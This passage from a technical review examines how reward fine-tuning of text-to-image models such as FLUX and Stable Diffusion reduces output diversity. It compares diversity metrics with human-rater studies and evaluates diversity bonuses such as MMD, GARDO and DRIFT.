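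However, CLIPScore fell from 0.315 to 0.283 and the GenEval score from 0.663 to 0.517, so the model followed prompts less well. Better counting therefore probably doesn't explain the fall in layout dispersion.

The percentage changes are not comparable across the four scores. Face similarity rose by 40%, but the corresponding mean distance between faces fell by only 15%, from 0.720 to 0.609. A retrieval estimate can also change by a larger factor than an average distance when output becomes concentrated.

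Adding CLIPScore as a second reward restored much of Flow-GRPO's variety, raising style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133. But the HPS v2.1 score was lower, so part of the recovery may come from weaker optimisation. With DanceGRPO, the second reward improved three of the diversity scores but reduced style coverage further.

The losses may also understate how much preference training narrows a model's style. Guo and colleagues think the public FLUX.1 Dev had probably already been trained for aesthetics, which would make it a narrower starting point than a purely pretrained model.

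### Variety or obedience?

DivGenBench partly measures how closely a generator follows prompts, because every style prompt names a style and the tonal prompts name a tone. A generator that follows these words closely will produce a wide range of looks even if it has a single default look for every other prompt, while one that doesn't follow them will get a low score even if its default output varies.

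The results also suggest that style coverage partly reflects how well a model follows its prompts. Across FLUX and the eight trained models, the rank correlation between CLIPScore and style coverage is 0.82, so models that match their prompts better tend to cover more styles. The models are too few and too closely related for a precise estimate. D²-Align covers even more styles than FLUX, the model it started from, which may be because it learned to follow style words better.

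The scores also don't directly measure whether a model follows its prompts. If a model generated Cubist pictures when asked for Rococo and Rococo pictures when asked for Cubism, its style coverage would stay about the same. The same goes for a model that swapped dark and bright pictures. A full test would also check whether each image has the requested style or tone.

Users need to be able to change a new default look through the prompt, but DivGenBench cannot measure how uniform the images are when the prompt leaves the style open. Teotia and colleagues drew the same distinction for object attributes.

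Guo and colleagues used their pairs of original and rewritten captions to test more directly how closely models follow captions. They compared FLUX.1 Dev with DanceFlux, a version trained with DanceGRPO on HPS v2.1 and CLIPScore. In about 64% of cases, the picture DanceFlux made from the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than the picture it made from the original caption did.

They also scored both pictures with HPSv3, this time against the original caption. HPSv3 gives polished pictures higher scores, so a larger drop means that the generator moved further from its polished look when asked. The average drop was 3.2 points for FLUX.1 Dev, 1.1 for DanceFlux and 4.4 for FLUX.1 Krea. DanceFlux moved less than FLUX.1 Dev by both measures, about 35% as far according to HPSv3 and about 62% as far according to a separate model that rates each attribute.

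Expressions became harder to control too. On a test of how clearly a face showed the requested emotion, DanceFlux scored lower than FLUX.1 Dev for anger (0.27 vs. 0.51) but higher for happiness (0.61 vs. 0.50). The model seems to have moved towards particular kinds of image, since a general decline in following prompts would not explain the better result for happy faces.

DivGenBench also comes from the researchers who developed D²-Align, and its results help promote that method. D²-Align changes the prompt embedding that the reward compares with the image. It learns a vector b while the generator is frozen, then uses roughly the original embedding plus 2b during fine-tuning. This is much like adding "realistic" to every prompt, but with a learned vector instead of a word. Because b is chosen so that the base model's images score highly, the new reward probably also favours the base model's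 look.

The comparison does not match the models by reward. According to Chen and colleagues, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO trained for 300 steps, while SRPO and the second stage of D²-Align trained for 20. SRPO ended with a lower HPS v2.1 score than FLUX when trained on HPS v2.1 alone, so its good diversity scores are weak evidence about overoptimization. Adding the learned vector to DanceGRPO raised style coverage from 0.130 to 0.205 but lowered the HPS v2.1 score from 0.361 to 0.319, most of the way back to the base model's 0.310.

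D²-Align trained on HPS v2.1 and Flow-GRPO trained on both rewards each reached 0.343 on HPS v2.1, but D²-Align had a style coverage of 0.253 and a tonal spread of 0.412, compared with 0.133 and 0.316 for Flow-GRPO. D²-Align's advantage therefore doesn't come only from a smaller gain in reward, although the training rewards differed and the tables don't report variation between runs. The claim that existing methods narrow style is better supported than the ranking of D²-Align. It depends mainly on the comparison with FLUX, and Guo and colleagues found a similar loss of control in DanceFlux with different prompts and scores.

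### Style encoders and colour statistics

A style encoder such as CSD is useful because the pictures being compared may show unrelated objects. For example, DivGenBench includes a prompt for a fire hydrant in the Rococo style, but a Rococo painting is unlikely to contain one. A general encoder might match the generated image to a painting with a similar object or composition. CSD should be more likely to match it to a painting with similar brushwork, colour and finish.

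No encoder can completely separate style from content, because the two overlap. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a tool to copy the style of a reference picture, and the picture's subject often appeared in the result too. The reference set also limits what style coverage can measure. DivGenBench uses paintings, so the score may change only a little if photographs all acquire the same smooth skin and blurred background.

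One could measure the default look by generating images from prompts that leave the style open and calculating the average CSD distance between images for different prompts. If this average is much smaller for the fine-tuned model than for its base model on the same prompts and seeds, the fine-tuned model's default style has probably narrowed. Running the same prompts with style words added would show whether users can still get other styles.

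Colour statistics take little compute and need no neural network. They are easy to interpret and free of the biases that a style encoder may share with a CLIP-based reward. They can also show which property has changed. For example, if average saturation rises while its spread falls, the images have become more vivid and more alike in colour. But these statistics don't measure brushwork or faces, and two pictures with the same averages can look very different.

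DivGenBench measures brightness with the V channel of the HSV colour system, which is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values. Pure red and pure white therefore both have the maximum brightness of 1, although white looks much lighter. A model that produces more vivid colours can score higher on brightness even if its pictures don't look lighter.

A fixed scale also limits the spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the mean, so it falls from 0.5 at a mean of 0.5 to 0.3 at a mean of 0.9. Pictures pushed towards maximum saturation must therefore become more alike on this measure. Mannering and colleagues note a similar problem with predicted attractiveness, whose spread fell during fine-tuning partly because the scores were approaching their maximum.

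## Do the metrics move before human raters notice?

A diversity metric works as an early warning only if it falls before people would have noticed the problem anyway. Whether it does depends on what people see and what question they answer. Three events in a training run need separate dates:

- Diversity drop: a diversity metric falls by more than chance would explain.
- Set-level noticing: raters who see several images at once notice that the images have become alike.
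- Single-image reversal: raters who compare one image with another start to prefer images from an earlier checkpoint.

Whether a diversity metric moves before human raters notice a change depends partly on how many images and votes are collected. Suppose the change in diversity varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.08. Averaged over 256 prompts, the change has a standard error of 0.005, so a fall of 0.01 is two standard errors from zero. With 16 prompts, the fall would have to reach 0.04 to be as clear. The same applies to votes. If raters would split evenly between two equally varied sets, 400 votes are enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split, but with 16 votes the preference would have to reach 75%. A metric computed on thousands of images will therefore tend to show a change before a small panel of raters does. It is more informative to ask how much variety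 a model must lose before a typical viewer notices.

How soon raters notice a loss of diversity across a set of images also depends on what they are asked. Albuquerque and colleagues got far more accurate answers when they named the attribute to compare. They always showed two sets side by side, because people find it difficult to judge the diversity of a single set. A developer who looks only at the newest samples may therefore notice a loss later than a rater who compares them with the base model's images.

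### What votes on single images can miss

After reward fine-tuning, researchers usually test human preference by showing raters one image from each of two models for the same prompt and asking which is better. *Z-Reward* (2026) runs a blind version of this test with "Good-Same-Bad" votes and reports the net preference for the optimised model. Such a test can show when raters turn against the optimised model's individual images, but it can't reveal mode collapse because raters see only one image per model for each prompt.

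A collapsed model that produces one very good picture for each prompt can win 70% of the votes, the same share it would win with thousands of different pictures of equal quality, because raters never see two of its images for the same prompt. Repeating each prompt with eight seeds would let raters recognise the picture, but they would still be asked which image is better, so the repeated picture would still win.

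Style narrowing is a little easier to spot in such a test because raters see the same finish on prompt after prompt, but they still record only which picture is better. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) nevertheless took its wins in human preference as a sign that its models resist collapse into very similar images.

Some researchers ask raters about damage instead of preference. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), which introduced SRPO, annotators compare three outputs and label the least detailed or most overprocessed one as "hacking". They have to label one of the three, so the rate compares methods but doesn't show whether any of them is damaged. A crisp, natural-looking picture would usually escape the label even if the model produced the same picture for every seed.

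### A timeline without people

Passaro and colleagues give the most detailed timeline of diversity and image scores within a run. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval using RAM with a weak KL penalty (β = 1), evaluated a checkpoint every 30 steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Training step | ImageReward, GenEval prompts | ImageReward, DrawBench | DreamSim diversity, GenEval prompts | DreamSim diversity, DrawBench |
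|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| 30 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.179 | 0.186 |
| Later | 1.19–1.23 (from step 120) | 0.98–1.09 | 0.155–0.168 (from step 60) | 0.174–0.201 (from step 60) |

Diversity on GenEval prompts fell by 41% in the first 30 steps, nearly nine tenths of its eventual loss. The runs took 157 steps on average to reach a GenEval score of 0.95, so this drop came in about the first fifth of that time. Thirty steps is still a lot of training, since each step uses 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or about 35,000 images over the 30 steps. Diversity and the GenEval score had both changed substantially by the first evaluation, so the timeline can't show which changed first within those 30 steps.

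ImageReward scores show no reversal in the quality of individual images. They kept rising on GenEval prompts and stayed well above the base model's score on DrawBench, even though diversity never recovered. Passaro and colleagues conclude that held-out rewards are unsuitable for measuring reward hacking, so they report these rewards but do not use them to measure it.

However, ImageReward is a model standing in for human raters, and in its original tests it agreed with individual human choices only 65% of the time. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) assessed several reward models and found that even those trained on human data often matched human assessments poorly. The predicted preference is also small. Under ImageReward's training loss, a rise of 0.28 means about 57% of people would choose the step-30 image over the base model's. Confirming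 that would take about 200 human votes.

A more important limit is that ImageReward scores single images, so it can't substitute for raters who see sets of them. When Passaro and colleagues asked for four clocks, the base model varied the colours and used both Roman and Arabic numerals, while a RAM model lost these variations. A rater could notice the loss by comparing several of these pictures, but not by looking at a single well-drawn one.

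### How large a loss do people see?

FID, DINO diversity (the mean DINO distance between images for the same prompt) and log covariance distance all got worse as Sorokin and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2.1 with ReFL. A change in style alone can worsen FID. Log covariance distance, which Jena and colleagues proposed, is more informative here because it compares how widely the features spread and ignores shifts in their average. Its rise suggests that the images had lost variety as well as changing style.

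Sorokin and colleagues also show images from three stages of training and describe them as becoming more appealing and more alike at the same time. This is a human judgement of how sets of images changed, but the researchers knew which stage each set came from.

The ImageReFL user study compared finished models from ReFL and ImageReFL. In ImageReFL, the proposed remedy, the base model performs the early denoising steps and a fine-tuned model performs only the last ones (10 of 40 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5 of 40 for Stable Diffusion XL). Participants saw a caption and two rows of images, one row from each method, in random order. They chose which row was more diverse, which matched the caption better and which was more appealing, or said they had no preference. Twenty people cast 4,800 votes, with three people judging each task.

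| Base model and reward | DINO diversity, ReFL | DINO diversity, ImageReFL | ImageReFL more diverse | ImageReFL fits caption better | ImageReFL more appealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, HPS v2.1 | 0.172 | 0.220 | 74.0% | 51.8% | 45.9% |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 0.179 | 0.217 | 74.1% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| SDXL, HPS v2.1 | 0.153 | 0.212 | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.122 | 0.209 | 77.3% | 60.8% | 68.8% |

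The first row is the most useful for the question of order. At that checkpoint, people clearly saw that the ReFL images were more alike, yet found them at least as appealing as the more varied images. Each percentage is based on at most about 400 votes, so its standard error is about 2.5 points. The 74.0% for diversity is therefore far from an even split, but the 45.9% for appeal could easily reflect one.

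In the other three settings, people preferred ImageReFL to ReFL for both appeal and diversity by the end of the runs, so the study can't show which preference appeared first. Participants also judged appeal on whole rows of images, so ReFL's repetition itself may have put them off. Jena and colleagues had people compare sets of nine images from a fine-tuned model and from annealed importance guidance, and the more varied sets also won on quality.

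The table also gives a rough idea of how much lost variety people can see. ReFL's DINO diversity was 17% to 41% lower than ImageReFL's, and voters chose ImageReFL as more diverse 69% to 77% of the time. Votes for ImageReFL didn't always rise with the gap. The gap in the third row is larger than in the second, but fewer people chose ImageReFL. Still, most people noticed even the smallest gap.

The metric can detect much smaller changes than that. Sorokin and colleagues give an error of ±0.003 for DINO diversity, while the smallest gap in the table is 0.037. A model could therefore lose a measurable amount of variety that is still smaller than any loss tested on people. Within this range, the metric probably moves before raters notice, but that depends on how small a loss they can see.

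In the RAM timeline, DreamSim diversity was 41% below the base model's by step 30, about the same relative gap as the largest in the ReFL study. If that comparison holds, most people shown images from both models would already have picked the base model's as more varied. The metric would then have moved at most about 30 steps before raters comparing sets of images noticed, while ImageReward scores suggest no reversal at all in judgments of single images. However, DreamSim and DINO distances have different scales, so the same percentage fall may look different to a viewer.

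### People who rate every epoch

Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, came closest to having people judge a model throughout training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time, such as "photo of one blue rose in a vase". For prompts like this, the model generated 64 images per epoch, and an evaluator marked each one as good or bad and picked the best, which gave 512 judgements over eight epochs. The researchers used these labels to train an embedding that placed good images close to the best one, then rewarded new images for their similarity to the best one in that embedding.

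They also computed several metrics for every epoch. Mean pairwise CLIP distance between images tended to fall, ImageReward stayed roughly level, and the match between image and prompt improved. By the final epoch, evaluators judged 81% of the blue-rose images successful, compared with 35% for the base model. For mountains seen from a train window, the rate rose from 41% to nearly 100%. In these runs, people became more satisfied with individual images while measured variety fell, as in the RAM timeline.

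But the fall in diversity is weak evidence of overoptimization, because the method narrows the output on purpose. The reward favours images that resemble one particular picture. New images also start from noise close to the noise behind earlier good images, and half start close to the noise behind the best one. Evaluators may have wanted the narrowing. On the mountain prompt, one evaluator preferred green scenery and another preferred snow, and each model's images still reflected its evaluator's preference when the model was given a related prompt.

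The evaluators saw 64 images for the same prompt in every epoch, so they were well placed to notice sameness, but Hiranaka and colleagues asked them only whether the images succeeded. Also asking them in each epoch how varied the batch looked would have shown when they noticed any loss of variety, and their answers could have been compared directly with the CLIP curve.

### The same models judged both ways

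Chen and colleagues had people judge single images and sets of images from the same five models: FLUX.1 Dev and versions of it fine-tuned with DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO, SRPO and their own method, D²-Align. Each study had 20 raters.

In the single-image study, raters saw one image from each model for each of 100 prompts, all made from the same seed and shown blind in random order. They picked the best image overall and the best for detail, colour and match to the prompt. D²-Align received 48.2% of the overall votes. It also led on detail with 61.7%, ahead of SRPO with 16.5%.

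For the set-level study, Chen and colleagues used 20 prompt templates for each of DivGenBench's four properties, which gave 80 sets of images. Raters chose the model whose images best showed the requested variety without repetition. The table gives the results for tone and style. SRPO's share for tone and DanceGRPO's share for style are each 100% minus the other four models' shares.

| Model | Chosen for tonal variety | Chosen for style variety |
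|---|---|---|
| D²-Align | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| FLUX (base model) | 26.7% | 18.2% |
| SRPO | 21.6% | about 23% |
| DanceGRPO | 10.3% | about 13% |
| Flow-GRPO | 7.7% | 8.6% |

Raters clearly saw the narrowing. If all 20 raters judged all 20 tonal sets, there were 400 votes, and the 19-point gap between FLUX and Flow-GRPO is far too large to be due to chance. Flow-GRPO also scored well below FLUX on the automatic DivGenBench metrics for tone and style. The metrics and the set-level raters therefore agreed about the finished models, but this doesn't show which would have detected the narrowing first.

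If people who judged single images preferred Flow-GRPO to FLUX, then raters noticed a problem in sets of images before their preference on single images reversed. A five-way vote for the best image is poorly suited to testing this, because a model gets few votes whether it usually comes second or last. On detail, D²-Align and SRPO took 78.2% of the votes, which left 21.8% for FLUX, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO combined. Direct comparisons between FLUX and each fine-tuned model would have avoided this problem.

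Five-way voting affects the set-level results too. On tone, FLUX received 78% of the votes that went to either FLUX or Flow-GRPO. Some raters who liked FLUX's range of tones may have voted for D²-Align because they liked its range slightly better, so FLUX's lead over Flow-GRPO could be even larger in a direct comparison.

The question also combined variety with instruction following, because the prompts asked for particular tones and styles. A model that ignored a request for dim lighting would have lost votes even if its pictures varied in other ways. The study was also used to support D²-Align, which won on all four properties. The low scores of Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO relative to FLUX are more convincing than D²-Align's own result, because they don't depend on how D²-Align performed.

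### When damage shows first

Reward fine-tuning can also make the content of individual images unrecognisable. Kang and colleagues call this semantic collapse, distinguish it from diversity collapse, and measure it with per-image scorers such as ImageReward. If semantic collapse came first, people looking at single images would see a problem before any diversity metric fell.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that how soon people notice overoptimization depends on the reward. A text-rendering reward checks only the spelling, so a model can raise it with visibly damaged images. PickScore depends on the quality of the whole picture. A model trained with PickScore can also move away from the images it learned during pretraining, but people are less likely to notice because its pictures still look good.

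Han and colleagues found severe damage when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with FlowDPO, which learns from a fixed set of paired better and worse images instead of scoring new ones. They chose the pairs for text accuracy. At a guidance strength of 4.5, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.70, but the GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.46 and HPSv3 from 8.68 to 6.83. In a toy version where valid outputs lie on a curved surface, one setting of FlowDPO put 92% of the points in the preferred region but none close to the surface. They did not track diversity, so their results show that damage can be obvious but not that it comes before a loss of variety.

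Preference rewards can also cause obvious damage. When *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained FLUX.1 Dev on HPS v2, the reward kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward instead made the images drift towards an unnaturally dark style, and the damage appeared later. The researchers judged this timing by inspecting the images themselves, and there is no diversity curve to compare it with, so variety could have fallen long before step 160.

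Held-out scores from other training runs give partial timelines. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps. When the reward came from a detector or a prompt-matching model, preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores declined as the reward rose. With HPS as the reward, the scores collapsed shortly after step 1,200. In *Reward Score Matching* (2026), training on GenEval reduced PickScore only modestly and late in the run, while CLIPScore rose. Passaro and colleagues saw diversity fall steeply at the start of training on GenEval. The two papers used different training methods, but their results suggest that diversity falls before single-image quality when GenEval is the reward.

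In a closer test, Passaro and colleagues trained RAM models with different KL penalties to the same text-rendering score of 0.96, then measured ImageReward and diversity.

| Model | ImageReward, text prompts | ImageReward, DrawBench | Diversity, text prompts | Diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.258 | 0.274 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.128 | 0.245 |
| RAM, β = 4 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.185 | 0.249 |
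| RAM, β = 5 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.192 | 0.252 |

With β = 4 or 5, diversity on text prompts fell by more than a quarter, but ImageReward stayed slightly above the base model's. With β = 2, both fell sharply. So a model can learn to spell and lose substantial measured diversity without apparent damage to its images, though part of that loss comes from spelling the words correctly. These results are consistent with diversity falling before image quality, but they come from separate runs. Confirming the order would require tracking both metrics over the course of the β = 2 run.

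The DrawBench columns are less clear. With β = 2, diversity on these general prompts fell by 11%, which is less than any gap in the ReFL user study, so raters might have missed it. ImageReward fell from 0.86 to 0.71, which is only slightly more than the variation between runs. A fall that size means about 54% of people would prefer the base model's image. People might have noticed worse images before they noticed repetition, but these results aren't enough to show it.

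Image damage can also delay a drop in the diversity metric, because noise and broken objects add distance between images, which may hide a loss of variety in composition. A rater could then reject the images while the metric is still flat.

### Which order does the evidence support?

No published study appears to have asked people to rate the images from each successive checkpoint of a reward fine-tuning run as a set while also tracking a diversity metric or FID. The closest studies each lack some part of this design.

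| Run | Successive checkpoints | Diversity metric | Who judged the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM on GenEval | every 30 steps | DreamSim | ImageReward, one image at a time |
| ReFL on HPS v2.1 | for the metrics only | DINO distance and FID | 20 people, comparing rows from finished models |
| HERO | every epoch | CLIP distance | one evaluator per run, judging whether each image succeeded |
| FLUX with four training methods | none | DivGenBench scores | 20 people per study, judging finished models |
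| FLUX on HPS v2 | throughout training | none | the researchers, by inspection |

The time needed for human ratings doesn't explain the gap. *It's Never Too Late*, which doesn't involve reward fine-tuning, showed people pairs of 2 × 2 grids and asked "which grid of images has higher variety?", collecting 10 votes for each of 80 simple prompts. Raters in the study by Albuquerque and colleagues took an average of 32 seconds to compare two sets of eight images. At that rate, comparing ten checkpoints with the base model on 50 prompts, with five raters per comparison, would take about 22 hours of rating time.

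For mode collapse, the evidence fairly firmly supports the claim that diversity falls before single-image ratings reverse. In the RAM timeline, much of the variety is lost early while ImageReward does not fall, and HERO's evaluators grew more satisfied with single images as diversity declined. This order is likely because people who compare images one at a time have no reason to object to a repeated picture if it is good. For the same reason, the reversal may never come.

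Researchers don't yet know whether the metrics move before people who see sets of images notice a change. It's plausible that they do, because the metrics can measure smaller differences than any that researchers have tested on people. But the loss in the RAM run was so fast that a rater who could compare against the base model's images might have noticed it at the first evaluation. The practical advantage of a metric may be that it runs automatically at every checkpoint, while people rarely look at sets that often.

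It is not known whether metrics or human raters detect style narrowing first, and the raters could easily be first. A person looking through samples can notice the recurring faces and spots of light that Sorokin and colleagues described, without needing a special test, while a within-prompt metric may not fall at all. Chen and colleagues compared images across prompts using both metrics and raters, and both detected the narrowing, but only in finished models.

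When the main problem is visible damage, diversity metrics can move either before or after raters notice. If the KL penalty is weak and the reward ignores appearance, individual images can become obviously worse, and raters or held-out scores may give the first warning. The text-rendering results suggest that variety often falls before this happens, but they come from one training method and use ImageReward instead of human raters.

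## Do the metrics still work once a model is trained on them?

When reward fine-tuning reduces variety, an obvious remedy is to add a diversity metric to the reward. The metric then becomes part of the proxy reward, so a rise in it is weaker evidence that variety has increased. The model may be producing more varied images, or it may have found changes that raise the metric without making the images look more varied to people. Telling these apart requires a measure that was not used in training.

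### Turning a score for a set into a score for an image

Reward fine-tuning needs a number for each image, but diversity is a property of a set. One can convert a set's score into a bonus for each image by calculating how much the score would change if the model produced that image slightly more often. For the expected reward, that change is the image's own reward. For a diversity score, it depends on what else the model produces, so the same image can receive a large bonus while it is rare and almost none once it is common. Passaro and colleagues derive such bonuses for several metrics.

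The simplest one comes from mean pairwise distance. Each image earns a bonus equal to its average distance from the other images in its group, multiplied by a weight λ. In the earlier example with four teapot styles, suppose pictures in different styles are a distance of 1 apart and pictures in the same style are identical. A picture in a style with probability p has an expected distance of 1 − p from another picture, so its total reward is r + λ(1 − p).

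With λ = 0.5 and no KL penalty, the best style settles at 53%, the next two at 33% and 13%, and the worst disappears. The three remaining styles then have the same total reward of 0.533, so the model gains nothing by shifting probability between them. The mean reward is 0.24 and the effective number of styles is 2.6. Without the bonus, the optimal model would generate only the best style.

### Adding a pull towards the base model

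Average distance also rewards outliers, whether or not anyone would want them. The bonus that Passaro and colleagues derive from MMD, the kernel distance between two sets of images, has a second term that counteracts this:

bonus(x) = E[ρ(x, x′)] − E[ρ(x, y)].

Here x′ is another image from the current model, y is an image from the base model, and ρ is the Euclidean distance raised to the power 1.75. The first term pushes the model's images apart, and the second pulls them towards the base model's images. The method measures distances between latents, the compressed images that the generator works on before decoding them into pixels, so it needs no separate encoder. It uses eight base-model images per prompt.

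Suppose images differ on a single feature and ρ is the plain distance. The base model's images lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the fine-tuned model's group lies at 3, 3, 3 and 10. The image at 10 is 7 away from the rest of its group, while each image at 3 is on average only 2.3 away from the rest, so a purely pairwise bonus would strongly favour the outlier. The MMD bonus subtracts the average distance to the base images, which is 8.5 for the outlier. The outlier therefore gets 7 − 8.5 = −1.5, while the images at 3 get +0.8. If the fourth image were at 0 instead, where the base model has an image and the rest of the group does not, it would get +1.5 and the others −0.5.

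Passaro and colleagues added three such bonuses to RAM, the fast training method described earlier, and compared the models at the same proxy reward. In the table, diversity is the DreamSim distance computed with its OpenCLIP-based part, and drift from the base model is the per-prompt Fréchet distance on Inception features. For RAM without a bonus, the table shows the most diverse setting that reached the threshold in all three runs.

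| Matched at | Training | Diversity, task prompts | Diversity, DrawBench | Drift, task prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, 0.96 | RAM, β = 2 | 0.174 | 0.213 | 120 |
| | with MMD bonus, β = 2 | 0.196 | 0.221 | 111 |
| | with Fréchet bonus, β = 2 | 0.193 | 0.223 | 112 |
| | with pairwise bonus, β = 2 | 0.225 | 0.240 | 114 |
| Text rendering, 0.96 | RAM, β = 5 | 0.192 | 0.252 | 137 |
| | with MMD bonus, β = 4 | 0.197 | 0.261 | 125 |
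| | with Fréchet bonus, β = 4 | 0.213 | 0.255 | 121 |
| | with pairwise bonus, β = 5 | 0.224 | 0.281 | 136 |

The bonuses work roughly as expected from their formulas. The pairwise bonus, which only pushes images apart, raises diversity most but hardly reduces drift on text rendering. The other two reduce drift more. All three add less than a tenth to the time per training step.

The pairwise bonus produced the largest gain in diversity, 29% on GenEval, and its training target is also the closest match to the test metric. The MMD bonus raised diversity by 13% on GenEval and by 3% on text rendering, where the difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

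### Why encoders used in training don't count

Passaro and colleagues leave a score out of their count of wins and losses if it was computed with an encoder that the bonus used, or with a close relative of that encoder. Their text-rendering results show why. The pairwise bonus used the DINO-based part of DreamSim, and on that part the trained model scored 0.355 on text prompts, 16% above the base model's 0.307. On the OpenCLIP-based part, which training did not use, it scored 0.224, 13% below the base model's 0.258. Someone who checked only the DINO-based score would conclude that fine-tuning had made the images more varied.

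Training on the score explains only a little of this disagreement. RAM without a bonus was already 5% below the base model on the DINO-based part and 26% below it on the other part. Correct spelling may partly explain this gap. Compared with RAM at the same β, the bonus raised the trained score by 22% and the held-out score by 17%, so most of the improvement carried over.

Some held-out scores are more independent of the training bonus than others. DreamSim's two parts were both tuned on human judgements of similarity, so the pairwise bonus may have indirectly improved the OpenCLIP score. The Fréchet bonus used three encoders other than Inception, but the drift measurement uses the same formula. The MMD bonus shares neither an encoder nor a formula with the metrics in the table, so its gains, though smaller, are the best evidence that a bonus of this kind can preserve variety.

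### GARDO's rule for good images only

GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, includes a different diversity bonus. For each image in a group, it computes the cosine distance between the image's DINOv3 embedding and the nearest embedding of another image in the group. If the image's advantage is positive, meaning its proxy reward is above the group's average, GARDO multiplies the advantage by that distance. It leaves negative advantages unchanged.

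For example, suppose four images have advantages of 1.2, 0.8, −0.5 and −1.5, and nearest-neighbour distances of 0.05, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.60. The new advantages are 0.06, 0.24, −0.5 and −1.5. Training now favours the second image four times as strongly as the first, although its reward is lower. The last image is the most unusual, but its advantage stays at −1.5 because its reward is low. If each advantage instead received a bonus of five times the distance, minus the group's average bonus, the last image would rise from −1.5 to +0.25, and training would encourage it.

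He and colleagues also prefer multiplication because it avoids balancing the scales of two scores. Cosine distances between similar pictures are usually below 1, so the rule mostly shrinks the advantages of good images that have close neighbours, although the researchers describe it as amplifying the advantages of diverse images.

The rule withholds the bonus only from images that the proxy reward scores as bad. Under a spelling reward, a noisy picture of a correctly spelled sign can still receive the bonus for being unusual. As a separate safeguard, GARDO applies the KL penalty to the roughly 10% of images whose proxy reward ranks much higher than their scores from ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. He and colleagues list those two scorers among the unseen metrics, but both influenced training, so PickScore, HPSv3 and CLIPScore are better checks.

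At a GenEval score of 0.95, adding the diversity rule to the rest of GARDO raised measured diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, above the base model's 21.84. HPSv3 rose from 8.61 to 9.27 and PickScore from 22.10 to 22.34. On text rendering, diversity rose from 19.89 to 21.60 at almost the same proxy reward, and HPSv3 rose from 9.22 to 9.75. The better per-image scores make it unlikely that the extra diversity was mostly noise. But He and colleagues measured diversity with DINOv3, the same encoder they used in training, so the claim that the model became more varied than its base needs support from another encoder.

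The rule preserved less variety with another training method. When He and colleagues applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, diversity was 14.57, which is higher than the 11.78 without GARDO or a KL penalty but still a third below the base model.

### DRIFT and DiverseGRPO

DRIFT, Liu and colleagues' method from *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, uses nearly the same pairwise bonus as Passaro and colleagues. It rewards each image for its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. It caps this bonus, standardises it separately from the proxy reward, and adds the two.

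DRIFT also adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training and selects which images to train on. It generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps the half that forms the tightest cluster in DreamSim space. Liu and colleagues argue that this helps preserve diversity because images with outlying rewards make the model's outputs narrow too quickly. In their test with 16 generated images per prompt, training on the selected eight gave a CLIP diversity of 0.168, compared with 0.129 when they trained on all 16.

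DRIFT also proves that the bonus leaves the optimal model unchanged, but the proof doesn't apply to the bonus it uses. Results of this kind require the added quantity to be zero, or at least constant, at the end of the process. In DRIFT, that quantity is the diversity of the finished image, which varies. The teapot example shows that a pairwise bonus changes the optimum, as it must to keep the optimal model from producing only one picture.

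DiverseGRPO, from a different team, sorts each group's images into clusters by content and bases the bonus on cluster size. It also uses a stronger KL penalty at an early stage. The three rules can treat the same group very differently. Suppose 22 of 24 images are near-copies of one good picture, the other two are near-copies of another, and the distance between the two pictures is 1. DRIFT's average distance is about 0.09 for the common picture and 0.96 for the rare one. DiverseGRPO's bonus for small clusters also favours the rare picture. GARDO's nearest-neighbour distance is close to zero for all 24 images, so the rare picture gets no advantage.

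Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore as the proxy reward. The table gives diversity measured with DreamSim, which DRIFT used in training, and with CLIP and the Vendi score, which it did not use as rewards.

| Method | Proxy reward (rescaled) | DreamSim | CLIP | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.265 | 0.748 | 0.268 | 79.0 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.111 | 36.9 |
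| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.110 | 43.7 |
| GARDO | 0.618 | 0.457 | 0.126 | 42.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.653 | 0.450 | 0.124 | 41.4 |
| DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.143 | 44.9 |

All three methods kept more variety than plain GRPO on every measure and also reached a higher reward, so weaker optimisation doesn't explain the difference. But their variety remained far below the base model's. GARDO's CLIP diversity was less than half of the base model's, so its GenEval result, which was above the base model's, doesn't extend to this preference reward.

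DRIFT's lead over DiverseGRPO is 27% on DreamSim, 15% on CLIP and 8% on the Vendi score. The lead is smaller on the measures outside the reward, as one would expect if part of the gain were specific to the trained metric. The Vendi score may also have changed less because it was calculated over several prompts together, which makes it less sensitive to variety within each one. The calculation must have pooled prompts, since the base model scores 79 and each prompt had only 40 images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DRIFT's lead is more even, at 7%, 9% and 3% on the same three measures.

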